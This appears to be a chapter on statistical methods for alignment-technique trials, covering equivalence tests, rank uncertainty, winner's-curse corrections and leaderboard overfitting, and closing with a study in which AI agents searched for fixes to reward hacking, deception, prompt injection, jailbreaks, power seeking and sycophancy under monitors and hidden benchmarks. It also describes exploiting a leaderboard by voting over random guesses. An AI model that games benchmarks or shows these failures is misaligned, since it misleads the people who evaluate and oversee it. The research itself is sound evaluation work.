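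### Showing that two techniques are equivalent

Li's claim that the choice of variant hardly matters calls for an equivalence test. An ordinary test assumes that two techniques are equal unless the data show a difference. An equivalence test instead assumes that they differ by at least some margin unless the data show that the difference is smaller.

The organisers first choose the largest difference they would consider unimportant, for example one point. They then run two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one to rule out that the new technique is worse by a point or more, and the other to rule out that it is better by a point or more. Both tests must succeed. An easier, equivalent method is to calculate a 90% confidence interval for the difference and check whether it lies entirely between −1 and +1.

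Hinge, a DPO variant with a different loss function, scored only 0.11 points above DPO, with a *p*-value of 0.94. Despite the high *p*-value, the 90% interval for their difference, −2.7 to +2.9 points, is too wide to establish that the two are equivalent within one point, or even within two. It would take about 88 runs of each to have an 80% chance of showing equivalence within one point, assuming the two were truly equal and had DPO's standard deviation. A margin of three points would need only about ten runs of each.

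Li could claim that all 19 variants are equivalent to DPO only if all 19 equivalence tests passed. That claim needs no correction for multiple tests, because a single lucky result isn't enough to support it. If Li instead claimed equivalence only for the variants that passed, the tests would need a correction.

Equivalence tests are especially useful for cheap techniques. If a test shows that a short honesty prompt performs within two points of an expensive training method, most developers should choose the prompt. Researchers have to set the margin before they see the results, since otherwise they may be tempted to choose one just wide enough to contain the confidence interval.

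### How uncertain a rank is

Published rankings usually give each technique a single rank, such as 4th of 20, with no indication of how certain it is. Mogstad, Romano and colleagues (2024), in *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighbourhoods and Academic Achievement*, show how to calculate a confidence set for a rank, which is a range of ranks that contains the true one with, for instance, 95% probability. They developed the method for rankings of places, such as countries ranked by their pupils' test results.

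*csranks* (Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues, 2024) explains the steps and provides free software for them. The analyst first calculates confidence intervals for the differences between arms, wide enough that there is a 95% probability they are all correct, and then counts how many other arms are significantly better and significantly worse than each arm. If three of 20 arms are significantly better than an arm and five are significantly worse, its true rank is between 4th and 15th.

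The intervals can be narrower if only one arm's rank is of interest, because they only have to cover that arm's 19 differences instead of all 190. Chetverikov and colleagues also describe a confidence set for the best, which contains every arm that cannot be ruled out of first place based on the data. This set is probably the most useful result for someone choosing a technique, because they can pick the cheapest or safest one in it.

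Applying these steps to Li's 20 variants, with the noise pooled across all arms as in Tukey's test, two variants have to be about 6 points apart to differ significantly. This gives the following ranges:

| Variant | Published rank | 95% range for the true rank |
|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 1 | 1–14 |
| DPO | 12 | 1–18 |
| AlphaPO | 19 | 15–20 |
| SimPO | 20 | 19–20 |

Fourteen of the 20 variants, including ordinary DPO, could be the best. The comparison is much more informative about the bottom of the ranking than the top. The same doubts about duplicated runs apply here, and accounting for them would widen the ranges further.

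A confidence set can also show that a ranking is reliable. When Mogstad and colleagues re-examined international school tests, the conclusions about which countries did best and worst in reading, maths and science mostly held up. They also ranked areas of the United States by children's chances of moving up the income scale. The ranges were narrow for the 50 most populous areas but became much less informative when the ranking included every area, or smaller ones such as counties. The ranges are likely to become less informative in the same way when a trial adds many arms with few runs each.

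The methods in *csranks* mostly rely on large-sample approximations, and five runs per arm is a small sample. *Finite-Sample Valid Rank Confidence Sets* (2025) proposes methods that remain valid for small samples. Another exact method, originally for opinion polls, could work when a judge reads every arm's answer to a prompt and picks the best. Suppose the judge picks arm A 40 times and arm B 25 times. If the two were equally good, each of the 65 choices would be like a coin toss, and A would win at least 40 of them about 4% of the time. The analyst calculates this probability for every pair and applies Holm's procedure. This method is exact for any number of prompts, but it ignores random variation between training runs and accounts only for variation in the prompts.

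### What the gym study could tell apart

Even very large trials can leave most of a ranking unresolved. In the gym study, programmes averaged slightly more than 1,000 members each. Collins calculates that this gave a 90% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.32 visits a week between two programmes. But the estimated effects of the 53 programmes ranged only from −0.03 to 0.40 visits a week, so most of the true differences were probably too small to detect. This is why the study could not distinguish even the best programme from about half of the others.

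One team's entries show what this meant for its own question. The team wanted to know whether people exercise more when they hear that many others do, and whether a rising trend adds to the effect. Its four programmes changed weekly visits as follows:

| What members learned about other people's exercise | Effect on weekly visits |
|---|---|
| Many people exercise, and the number is rising | +0.345 |
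| Few people exercise | +0.193 |
| Few people exercise, but the number is rising | +0.052 |
| Many people exercise | −0.030 |

Only the top and bottom programmes differed significantly. At face value, the results show that mentioning a rising trend helped when many people exercised and hurt when few did, but this pattern is hard to explain and may well be noise. The team had planned for 3,000 members per programme, to detect a change of 15% to 20%, but recruited fewer.

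The comparisons with the control were much more secure. Milkman and colleagues estimated a false discovery rate of 5.07% for the 24 programmes that beat it, which means that about one of the 24 is expected to be a false positive. They used Storey and Tibshirani's method, which estimates roughly how many programmes do nothing from the number of large *p*-values. This works because *p*-values for programmes with no effect are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Collins misinterprets the 5.07% as the chance that any of the 24 is a false positive. He also estimates, by eye, that only around six of the 24 would remain significant with Bonferroni's correction.

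Differences were even harder to detect in an earlier trial of 19 vaccination messages on 47,000 patients. The messages raised vaccination by 2.1 percentage points on average, but the researchers could not reject the possibility that all 19 had the same effect. Collins calls it a megastudy "where we can't tell which message works". Equal effects were rejected in the later Walmart trial, which had almost 15 times as many patients. Organisers should test for equal effects across all arms before anyone interprets the ranking. If the test finds no differences, they can still recommend the cheapest arm, but they shouldn't explain why the top one did best.

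### Every choice of analysis is another test

Corrections for multiple comparisons only work if the analyst counts all the comparisons. A trial that compares 19 techniques with a control on five tests has 95 comparisons, which lowers the Bonferroni threshold to about 0.0005. Most people remember to count those but more easily forget unreported analyses, such as trying a second judge, averaging the results another way or leaving out an odd-looking run. Five independent attempts at the 5% level give a 23% chance of at least one false positive. Attempts on the same data are related, so the true chance is lower, but nobody can calculate it without knowing what the analyst tried.

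These choices can change which model looks safest. *SafetyRepro* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) scored three open models on five alignment tests, varying the wording of the prompt, the number of worked examples, the randomness of the answers and the scoring rule. This gave 48 combinations for four of the tests and 12 for the fifth. On every test, at least one pair of models changed places depending on the combination. On XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses harmless requests, the combinations produced all six possible rankings of the three models. The more standard settings alone produced five.

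Some of these reversals are probably close to ties, because the team counted any difference in scores, however small, and each test had only about 300 items. But the settings can have a large effect. When the team ran one of the models through three popular evaluation programs with nominally the same settings, its scores on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, differed by up to 21.7 points. The programs scored slightly different things. One compared the probabilities of the full answers, and another compared the probabilities of the letters A to D.

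Settling a single choice sometimes removes most of the disagreement between rankings. When the team scored TruthfulQA using only the probabilities of the answers, all 12 remaining combinations of choices gave the same ranking. When it used only freely written answers, 36% of combinations still reversed the majority's order for one pair.

A change in a ranking can be noise. *RankShift* (Afolabi and Lee, 2026) compared 16 models on converting scanned documents to text and varied how the scoring program matched their output to the correct text. With the format of the correct text fixed, changing the matching method reversed the order of between 9% and 20% of the pairs of models, but none of these reversal rates was significant after a correction for the false discovery rate. Switching between the two formats of the correct text reversed nearly a third of the pairs when the program matched the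 text piece by piece. Organisers who try alternative scoring rules should test the resulting changes for significance, with the same correction, before they conclude that a ranking is unstable.

Nießl and colleagues, who produced 288 rankings from one comparison, point out that readers of a benchmark study normally can't check when the researchers made their choices. Preregistering a dated public plan solves this problem. For a trial of alignment techniques, the plan should name the main measure, the control, the number of runs, the statistical test and its correction, and the margin for any claim of equivalence. It should also specify the prompts, judges and evaluation software in enough detail that another team could repeat the scoring exactly.

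The plan also specifies which comparisons to group together when correcting for multiple tests. An entrant who registers a single question in advance, such as whether adding a rising trend to a message increases its effect, should not have to correct for 50 other teams' questions. Someone who asks why two particular arms differ after looking through all the results should correct for every pair they could have chosen.

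Preregistration doesn't prevent later changes, which are sometimes necessary, for example if the judge turns out to mark meaningless answers as unsafe. *SafetyRepro* handled this reasonably well by fixing the settings, the allowed combinations and the measure of disagreement before the results were known, and by listing what was decided afterwards, including which results to highlight. A trial can do the same and publish the planned analysis next to the revised one. If the two analyses give different winners, new runs are a better way to choose between them than arguing about which analysis was right.

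## Why the winner's score is too high, and how to shrink it

The arm that comes first in a trial is usually both good and lucky. The luck won't carry over to the next training run, so the winner's measured score overstates how well it will do. This bias, called the winner's curse, arises even in a perfectly run trial where every arm's score is correct on average. Corrections for multiple comparisons don't remove it, because they change which differences count as significant but leave the scores as they are.

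### How much luck adds

Suppose a trial compares *K* equally good techniques, and each measured average differs from the true score by an independent random error with standard error *s*. With two techniques, the higher score is the midpoint of the two scores plus half the gap between them. The midpoint is correct on average, but the gap averages 1.13*s*, so the winner's score is on average 0.56*s* too high.

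For more techniques, let Φ(*x*) be the chance that one error is below *x* standard errors. The chance that all *K* errors are below *x* is Φ(*x*) multiplied by itself *K* times, and averaging over this distribution gives the expected size of the largest error:

| Equally good techniques | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner's average excess, in standard errors | 0.56 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 1.87 | 2.25 | 2.51 |

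Bowen and colleagues illustrate the effect with a coin-flipping simulation based on the earlier trial of 19 vaccination messages at Penn Medicine and Geisinger, two American health systems. They treated all the messages as equally good, like 19 people each flipping the same coin about 2,365 times. The coin's chance of heads was 44.1%, 2.1 percentage points higher than a control coin's. Over 1,000 simulations, the most successful flipper appeared to beat the control by 4.0 points on average.

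The formula gives the same answer. With 2,365 flips, a proportion near 44% has a standard error of 1.02 points. The best of 19 arms is expected to exceed the true gain by 1.84 standard errors, or 1.9 points. Adding this to the true gain of 2.1 points gives 4.0. The best message in the real trial beat the control by 4.6 points, only 0.6 points more than expected from the luckiest of 19 identical coins.

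The relevant standard error is that of the arm alone, because chance error in the shared control shifts every arm's comparison equally. If each of the 19 flippers had a separate control coin, the winner would also tend to be someone whose control scored low by chance, and the excess would rise to about 2.7 points. *Estimation in multi‐arm two‐stage trials with treatment selection and time‐to‐event endpoint*, a simulation study of clinical trials, likewise found that a common control group reduces the bias. Testing every arm on the same items reduces it in the same way.

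When the techniques really differ, part of the winner's lead is real. If their true scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation τ, the measured averages have a variance of τ² + *s*². On average, the real share of the winner's lead over a typical technique is

τ² / (τ² + *s*²).

The following table returns to the budget of 100 training runs, with a standard deviation of 2 points between runs, and adds the winner's measured lead:

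| Techniques | Runs each | Winner's measured lead if all are equal | Winner's measured lead if true scores vary by 1 point | True part of that lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 5 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| 50 | 2 | 3.2 | 3.9 | 1.3 |

The winner of the trial with 50 techniques would have the largest measured lead, but two thirds of that lead would be due to luck, so winners' measured leads are not comparable between trials of different sizes.

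### The shrinkage formula

Shrinkage corrects the scores by moving each one toward the average of all the arms. Berman and colleagues give the usual formula:

corrected score of arm *k* = α(*k*) × its measured average + (1 − α(*k*)) × the average of all arms,

where α(*k*) = τ² / (τ² + *s*(*k*)²).

The weight α(*k*) is the share of an arm's lead that is real, as defined above. The arm's standard error, *s*(*k*), is the standard deviation between its runs divided by the square root of the number of runs. The organisers can estimate τ², the variance of the true scores, by calculating the variance of the measured averages and subtracting the part that noise should contribute, which is the average of the *s*(*k*)². If the result is zero or less, the data give no sign that the arms differ, and every arm gets the same corrected score.

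This method is called empirical Bayes. A Bayesian analysis starts from an expectation and updates it with data, and here the expectation comes from the other arms. Bowen and colleagues suggest imagining that we can't yet see the data for one of the 19 messages. If the other 18 raised vaccination by 2.1 points on average, our best guess for the missing one is also about 2.1 points. Once we see its data, we should change that guess, but only as far as the data's precision justifies.

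If all the arms have the same standard error, they have the same weight, so shrinkage brings the scores closer together without changing their order. It then can't help anyone identify the best technique, but it does help them judge whether the winner's advantage is worth its cost.

The correction can change the ranking when arms have different standard errors. Suppose the average arm scores 50% and τ is 2 points. Arm A scores 54% with a standard error of 2 points, so its weight is 0.5 and its corrected score is 52%. Arm B scores 53% with a standard error of 1 point, so its weight is 0.8 and its corrected score is 52.4%. B is the better choice because more of A's lead over the average is likely to be luck. Such cases are common in trials that drop weak arms early.

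### Shrinking the 20 DPO variants

Li's comparison of 20 DPO variants shows how the formula works in practice. ORPO came first, with an average of 53.9% over five runs. With the noise pooled across all the variants, the calculation is:

1. The 20 averages have a mean of 49.1% and a variance of 15.3 squared points.
2. The average variance between runs of the same variant is 6.65, so noise contributes 6.65/5 = 1.33 to the variance of the averages.
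3. The estimate of τ² is 15.3 − 1.3 = 14.0, and the weight is 14.0/15.3 = 0.91.
4. ORPO's corrected score is 49.1 + 0.91 × 4.8 = 53.5%.

This correction is small, but its size depends heavily on the two worst variants, SimPO and AlphaPO. Without them, the mean is 50.1%, noise makes up a fifth of the variance instead of less than a tenth, and the weight falls to 0.81. ORPO's corrected score then falls to 53.2%, and its lead over ordinary DPO shrinks from 4.1 to 3.3 points.

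The method uses a single number, τ², to describe how much all the arms differ, so an outlier can distort the correction for every arm. SimPO's failure is good evidence that a variant can go badly wrong, but little evidence about whether ORPO is really better than DPOP or IPO. It still raises τ², which makes the formula shrink the differences among the top techniques less. Shrinkage would also underestimate a technique that really was far better than the rest, because it would pull its score toward the mediocre majority.

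*Shrinkage Estimators in Online Experiments* (Dimmery, Bakshy and Sekhon, 2019) found this pattern in simulations based on 17 Facebook experiments with between 3 and 72 arms. Shrinkage reduced the mean squared error of the estimates by about 15% on average and made the estimates for around 90% of the arms more accurate. The estimates that became less accurate were mostly those for the extreme arms, which include the winners. The simulations treated the original estimates as the true effects, but noise makes those estimates vary more than the true effects do, so the real benefit of shrinkage may be larger.

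One remedy they discuss is to limit how far shrinkage can move an outlying arm. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) describes another, developed at Meta. It replaces τ² with a separate value for each experiment, which grows with the size of the measured effect. Applied to distances from the average in the 18 remaining DPO variants, this formula lowers ORPO's score by 0.7 points, just as the ordinary one does. But it would take only 0.4 points off a variant 10 points above the average, while the ordinary formula would take off 1.9. The smaller correction seems reasonable, since a lead of nearly ten standard errors is hardly ever luck.

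Organisers could also leave out arms that clearly failed, as in the second calculation, by a rule set in advance.

Giving each variant its own standard error, instead of the pooled one, reverses the order of one pair. BetaDPO scored 45.8% and RDPO 46.8%, but BetaDPO's runs varied much more, so its corrected score is 47.7%, slightly above RDPO's 47.5%. ORPO's score hardly changes and is still 53.8%, because its five runs had a standard deviation of only 0.6 points. But the true standard deviation could be almost three times as large as an estimate from five runs. ORPO's estimate was also the smallest of 20, so it is probably too low for the same reason that a winner's score is too high. With so few runs per arm, the pooled standard error is safer.

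All of this assumes that the seed fault in Li's program did not make the five runs identical. If it did, the weight for the 18 variants would be about 0.03, and ORPO's corrected score would be 50.2%, almost the same as the average variant's.

### Other ways to correct the winner

Shrinkage assumes that the other arms are informative about the winner. Several other corrections do without that assumption.

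In sample splitting, the organisers choose the winner using half of the runs and estimate its score from the other half. The estimate is unbiased because the second half wasn't used to choose the winner. However, using only half the data for each step makes the choice less reliable and the estimate less precise. In cross-fitting, the organisers repeat the process with the halves swapped and average the two estimates. This recovers some precision, but different arms may win in the two halves, and then the average doesn't estimate either arm's score.

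The bootstrap estimates the bias by simulating the trial a few hundred times. Each simulation draws runs at random from each arm's existing runs, with repeats allowed, picks a winner, and records how far the winner's score exceeds the same arm's score in the real data. The average excess is the estimated bias, which the organisers subtract from the real winner's score. When the best arms' true scores are close together, the ordinary bootstrap doesn't work properly, even in large trials. The simulations start from measured scores, which are further apart than the true ones, so luck determines the winner less often than it would in a real trial. Modified versions avoid this problem but require a setting that can affect the result substantially.

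The economists Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey correct for the fact that an arm can win only by outscoring the runner-up. Their conditional method estimates the winner's true score as the one that would make its result typical among results that beat the runner-up. When the winner is far ahead, this condition hardly matters and the correction is small. When the runner-up is close behind, a winner with a much lower true score could easily have produced the same result by luck, so the correction can be large and the confidence interval extremely wide.

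Projection intervals are simpler. They are wide enough that, with 95% probability, every arm's interval contains its true score, so the guarantee holds for whichever arm wins. The hybrid method of Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey uses the conditional interval but cuts off any part outside a very wide projection interval.

Applied to ORPO, with SimPO and AlphaPO left out and the noise pooled, these methods give quite different results:

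| Method | Estimate of ORPO's true score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 53.9% | 51.8% to 56.0% |
| Shrinkage | 53.2% | 51.3% to 55.0% |
| Projection | 53.9% | 50.7% to 57.1% |
| Conditional | 51.2% | 38% to 56% |

The conditional interval is this long because DPOP finished only 0.27 points behind ORPO. Its lower end is close to SimPO's score, which is implausibly low for ORPO given that 16 of the other 17 variants scored above 46%. Shrinkage uses that information, but the conditional method ignores it. The shrinkage interval is somewhat too short because it treats the average and τ² as known exactly. For a trial of many similar techniques, the shrunken estimate with the projection interval is a reasonable combination.

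### Three megastudies with corrected winners

Bowen and colleagues applied several forms of shrinkage to the Penn-Geisinger trial, the gym study and the Walmart trial. To choose among them, they repeatedly divided the participants in half, estimated every arm's effect from one half and checked how well the estimates predicted the other. The amounts of shrinkage below come from the model that predicted best in each trial. The last column shows what the winner's gain over the control would be after shrinking by that amount.

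| Trial | Average arm's gain | Winner's measured gain | Shrinkage | Winner's gain after shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penn-Geisinger flu shots | 2.1 points | 4.6 points | 85% | 2.5 points |
| Gym visits per week | 0.17 | 0.40 | 77% | 0.22 |
| Walmart flu shots | 2.0 points | 2.9 points | 7% | 2.8 points |

In the first two trials, a typical arm would have done nearly as well as the winner. In the gym study, though, the result depends on the model. Two models shrank the effects by 77%, while the James–Stein method, which Duckworth and Milkman recommend for megastudies, shrank them by 20%, and a generalisation of it by only 8%. The winner's corrected gain could be anywhere from 0.22 to 0.38 visits. The models with heavy shrinkage predicted the held-out participants better in at least 91% of the comparisons, which is a good reason to prefer the lower figure, and also a reason for organisers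 to name the method, or the test for choosing it, in their plan.

The Walmart result looks much more reliable, and the trial was by far the largest, but Bowen and colleagues found another explanation for this apparent reliability. Ten of the 11 most successful treatments sent messages on more than one day, while ten of the 11 least successful sent them on a single day. The variation between these two groups justified giving the data a high weight. When Bowen and colleagues analysed only the 11 multi-day treatments, shrinkage rose to between 72% and 100%. The trial gives good evidence for sending a second text, but even with more than 300,000 patients, it was too small to show which multi-day treatment was best.

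The same thing could happen in an alignment trial. If half the arms are prompts and half are training methods, a large difference between the two kinds would make the ranking within each kind look more certain than it is. The organisers can avoid this by shrinking each arm's score toward the average of its own kind, if each kind has enough arms to estimate τ² separately.

The corrected intervals also make the winners' results less certain. For the Penn-Geisinger winner, the ordinary 95% interval started at a vaccination rate of 44.6%, above the overall average of 43.9%. The projection interval started at 43.7% and the hybrid interval at 43.8%, so the winning message may be no better than average. For the gym winner, the lower end fell from 0.20 extra visits a week to 0.07 with projection and to −0.03 with the hybrid method. The winning programme is unlikely to have reduced exercise, since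 the average programme increased it. As with ORPO, a close runner-up makes this kind of interval wide.

### What happened when researchers tested winners again

The original report on the Penn-Geisinger trial covered appointments until the end of December 2020. A follow-up, *A Randomized Trial of Behavioral Nudges Delivered through Text Messages* (2022), extended this to March 2021 and included 74,811 patients. The best message again told patients that a flu shot was "reserved for you", but it raised vaccination by 3.1 points instead of 4.6. This seems at first to confirm that the winner's score was too high.

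Most of this fall came from a drop in the control group's vaccination rate, from 42% to about 30%, because few patients who had not yet had a flu shot got one after December. The best message increased vaccination by 10% to 11% relative to the control in both reports. The follow-up also includes the patients from the original report, so any luck the winner had among them carries over, and we can't use the follow-up to measure the size of the winner's curse.

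*Effects of Ownership Text Message Wording and Reminders* (Buttenheim, Milkman and colleagues, 2022), a smaller study within the same trial, compared a message saying that a flu shot was reserved for the patient with a nearly identical one saying that flu shots would be available. The vaccination rate was 34.6% with the "reserved" message, 33.2% with the "available" message, and 31.3% with no message. The 1.4-point difference between the two wordings was not significant.

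Bowen and colleagues cite this as a sign that the reserved wording is no more effective than the plain one. That conclusion is too strong, because the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −0.9 to +3.7 points. Buttenheim and colleagues also note that the three most successful of the trial's 19 messages all used the reserved wording. This is better evidence for the wording than a single winner would be, since chance is less likely to have favored three messages with the same wording than just one. Still, the direct comparison suggests that much of the winner's gain came from getting any reminder.

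The Walmart trial tested a similar idea on different patients. Wharton's *Text Messages with "Reserved for You" Messaging Boosted Flu Vaccine Rates* reports that some of the same researchers designed the trial's winning "waiting for you" message. The Communication Initiative, a website on health communication, gives the winner's gain as 2.9 points, compared with an average of 2.0 for all 22 messages. The winner therefore beat the average message by 0.9 points, compared with 2.5 in the first Penn-Geisinger report. This smaller lead also comes from picking the best of many messages. With about 30,000 patients per arm, the best of 22 equally good messages would beat the average by about 0.5 points through luck alone.

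So the idea of ownership has some support beyond the first trial, but its advantage over other messages is probably well below the original 2.5 points. None of these studies sent the exact winning message to a new group of patients alongside a control.

A cleaner example comes from *The projack*, a paper on correcting this kind of bias. It describes a search through 480,000 genetic markers for links with the skin disease psoriasis, using about 2,750 people. Researchers then tested ten of the most significant markers on 10,000 people. All ten associations were weaker the second time, but the strongest one shrank comparatively little, since luck contributes less to the position of a result that is far above the others.

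### Running the winner again

The most convincing correction for an alignment trial is to retrain the winner and the control with new seeds and score them on new test items. The new runs' average needs no statistical adjustment, because they did not influence the choice of winner. New items matter because a technique can win partly by happening to suit the original ones.

Mudd and colleagues call large-scale replication prohibitively expensive for a company like Meta, which runs thousands of experiments on its users. The cost of replicating an AI trial depends on the model. At Li's prices, a DPO run on the 1.5-billion-parameter model costs about a dollar, so 20 new runs each of ORPO and DPO would cost roughly $40. Li's runs with the repaired seed did not include ORPO, but if both methods' scores varied between runs as much as DPO's did, the standard error of their difference would be 0.7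 points, about half that of the original comparison.

The organisers should publish the new average separately, since pooling it with the original runs would bring back part of the bias. They also need to decide in advance how many arms to rerun. If they rerun the top five and report only the best new score, they create a second, smaller winner's curse.

### Three ways to be wrong about the winner

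Berman and colleagues point out that people use the term "winner's curse" for two different errors, and that both are related to a third quantity, regret. Suppose technique A has a true score of 60% and technique B has a true score of 58%, but the trial measures A at 59% and B at 62%. The organisers choose B, and then:

- The selective winner's curse is the winner's measured score minus its own true score: 62 − 58 = 4 points.
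- The global winner's curse is the winner's measured score minus the true score of the best technique: 62 − 60 = 2 points.
- Regret is the true score of the best technique minus that of the chosen one: 60 − 58 = 2 points.

The three are always linked by the identity

selective winner's curse − global winner's curse = regret.

A developer who wants to know how well the chosen technique will work should care about the selective error. The global error matters to someone estimating how good the best technique in the trial is, for instance to judge how far the field has come. Correcting the winner's published score cannot reduce regret, because regret depends only on which technique the developer chooses. The identity also means that an estimate that is right on average for the chosen technique will be too low for the best one by the average regret.

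Berman and colleagues compared the corrections in simulated experiments, mostly with two arms, and found that none was best for every purpose. The uncorrected averages always gave the lowest regret. Cross-fitting removed the selective bias best when the arms were equal or moderately different, but the uncorrected score did best when the true gap was at least 0.8 standard deviations of an individual result. In simulations modelled on a commercial platform for testing websites, where 82% of the variations had no effect, shrinkage gave the smallest squared error with few arms, but the bootstrap did better than shrinkage as the number of arms grew. Berman and colleagues recommend their own new method for confidence intervals in many of these settings.

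Splitting the data has the largest effect on regret. Suppose one technique is truly one point better than another, scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, and each technique has ten runs. The organisers will pick the worse technique 13% of the time if they use all the runs to choose, and 21% of the time if they use only half. They should therefore use all the data to choose, and correct the winner's score afterwards.

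Removing the bias can also do harm, because it usually makes the estimate noisier. A developer who requires strong evidence before replacing an established technique may then reject a better one because the corrected result is too uncertain. Running both techniques a few more times would solve this better than going back to the inflated score.

The finding that large differences need no correction may not apply to small alignment trials, because the simulated experiments had between 10 and 50 results per arm. With only five training runs per arm, a true gap of 0.8 standard deviations is 1.3 times the standard error of the difference, and the worse of two techniques would still win about 10% of the time. *Estimation in multi‐arm two‐stage trials* also found that shrinkage can be more biased than no correction when the true differences are large, and that this gets worse with more arms. In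 a trial of 20 techniques with five runs each, luck still affects the winner, and a few very good or bad arms can distort the shrinkage. New runs of the winner are therefore especially valuable in such a trial.

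## Trials in which entrants see the leaderboard and submit again

In a one-shot trial, the organisers collect all the techniques before anyone sees a score. In an open contest, scores appear on a leaderboard as entries arrive, and entrants use them to design their next attempt. This can produce much better techniques, but it undermines the usual statistical methods. The organisers can't correct for the number of comparisons because nobody knows it in advance. Entrants also base new entries on earlier scores from the same test items, so their techniques may come to suit those particular items, a problem statisticians call adaptive overfitting.

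*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a simple way to exploit a leaderboard. Suppose a test has 200 yes-or-no questions with hidden answers, and an entrant who knows nothing submits 150 sets of random guesses. The luckiest set will score about 59%, which is the ordinary winner's curse. The entrant can do better by keeping every set that scored above 50% and answering each question as the majority of those sets do. Each of these sets agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. The combined set will score about 69%, but it would get only 50% on new questions.

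When an entrant keeps every change that raised the score, the final technique includes some changes that helped only by luck. This is similar to entering random guesses, though nobody does that in an alignment trial.

### A contest among AI agents

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) ran an open contest for alignment techniques with AI agents as entrants. The agents, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, proposed 1,601 training methods to address ten alignment failures in small open models.

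For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a shared literature survey and the other agents' results, then described a new method and wrote the code for it. After a monitor approved the code, the agent trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program scored the trained model and posted the result and code where all five agents could build on them.

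The score came from three to five public benchmarks per failure, with about 200 test items each on average. It was the geometric mean of the headroom closed, and a method got zero if it failed to improve any one of them. These are the winning scores, as given by Chen and colleagues:

| Failure | Behaviour to reduce | Target model | Headroom the winner closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a proxy for the goal | Qwen3.5-2B | 96% |
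| Deception | Stating what it knows to be false when under pressure | Gemma-2-2B | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in the data it processes | Qwen3.5-2B | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complying with disguised harmful requests | Phi-4-mini | 67% |
| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group shape the text | Olmo-3-7B | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Revealing personal information | Phi-4-mini | 57% |
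| Power seeking | Taking harmful or covert actions for advantage | Llama-3.2-3B | 41% |
| Hallucination | Making claims that the source doesn't support | Llama-3.2-3B | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without knowing | Olmo-3-7B | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's mistaken belief | Qwen3.5-2B | 26% |

The percentages don't show which failures are hardest to fix, because each failure had its own benchmarks and model. Most of the 1,601 methods were variants of one or two techniques for each failure. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and for power seeking, 95% used DPO or a similar method.

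An earlier version of the study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, includes an appendix on a sycophancy follow-up that came closer to comparing kinds of technique. When the agents could use only plain SFT, their best method closed 4.5% of the headroom, or 6.0% if they also had to take all the data from public datasets. Adding self-distillation, in which the model learns to match the word probabilities of a copy of itself, raised this to 18.7%, and lifting all the restrictions raised it to 26.4%. Each condition had only one search, so the small gap between the two SFT results is weak evidence that the data restriction made a difference.

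### Thirty human ideas with one attempt each

The trial also tested 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. They had up to eight hours to write down each idea and saw no scores. Chen's team implemented the ideas and trained each one with three seeds. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The best human ideas closed 12% of the headroom for sycophancy and 10% for jailbreaks.

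This comparison mainly shows the value of being able to try again. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the check for lost capability and scored above zero. An agent that got a zero could see which benchmark had failed to improve and fix the problem in its next attempt, but the researchers could not. The trial also compared the best of roughly 150 agent methods with the best of one to seven human ideas. Chen and colleagues say this biases the agents' score upward and that they do not treat the result as a direct comparison. A fairer test would compare the human ideas with the agents' first attempts, or let the researchers revise their ideas too.

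The team also started 30 new searches, each from one of the human ideas, and compared them with 30 searches that started without a human idea. The two groups reached similar scores.

According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the agents closed an average of 85% of the headroom for deception across several searches, compared with 82% in the main search. The search therefore reliably finds high-scoring methods. But each search's result is the best of many noisy scores, so averaging several searches does not remove the upward bias.

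### How the trial guarded against selection

Before training, each agent had to write a short paper describing its method, data and settings. The system froze this paper before any result existed, and a monitor checked that the code matched it. This stops an agent from inventing a rationale after seeing a good result, but it doesn't reduce the role of luck in the best of 150 scores.

The agents knew the names of the benchmarks but never saw the test items. They submitted a trained model instead of a list of answers. The scoring program ran under a separate user account and returned only overall scores. These restrictions rule out the majority vote over random guesses, but not slower forms of overfitting.

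Each failure also had a hidden benchmark that the agents did not know about. For all ten failures, the top method on the leaderboard did better on this benchmark than the untreated model. The hidden benchmarks played no part in choosing those methods, so this result is free of selection bias. For some failures, however, the hidden benchmark was only another part of a benchmark that the agents were already optimising. The hidden test for power seeking, for example, used new games from the same collection.

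The team then used the hidden benchmark to choose one of the leading methods for each failure, which may have inflated the chosen methods' scores on it. Their final test was a separate audit with Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model invents scenarios and talks to the model being tested. A judge then rates the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 to 10. The chosen methods did better than the untreated model on almost every failure, in conversations of one, three and five turns. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge, so it may have missed the same problems in both roles.

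In another experiment, the team dropped this separation. Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 ways to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, using Petri itself as the score. Its best attempt closed 65% of the gap to perfect behaviour, compared with 72% for the released model. The 65% is the best of many attempts to optimise the Petri score, so the true difference may be larger than seven percentage points.

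### Did the top of the leaderboard mean anything?

Chen and colleagues audited methods from different parts of the leaderboard for two failures, deception and prompt injection, with lower scores being better. On deception, the untreated model scored 7.5, a method near the middle of the leaderboard 5.4, and the winner 5.7. On prompt injection, the scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. Nearly all the improvement came between the untreated model and the middle of the leaderboard. We would expect this if the later gains came from luck or from fitting the benchmarks, but four methods per failure are too few to rule out small real gains.

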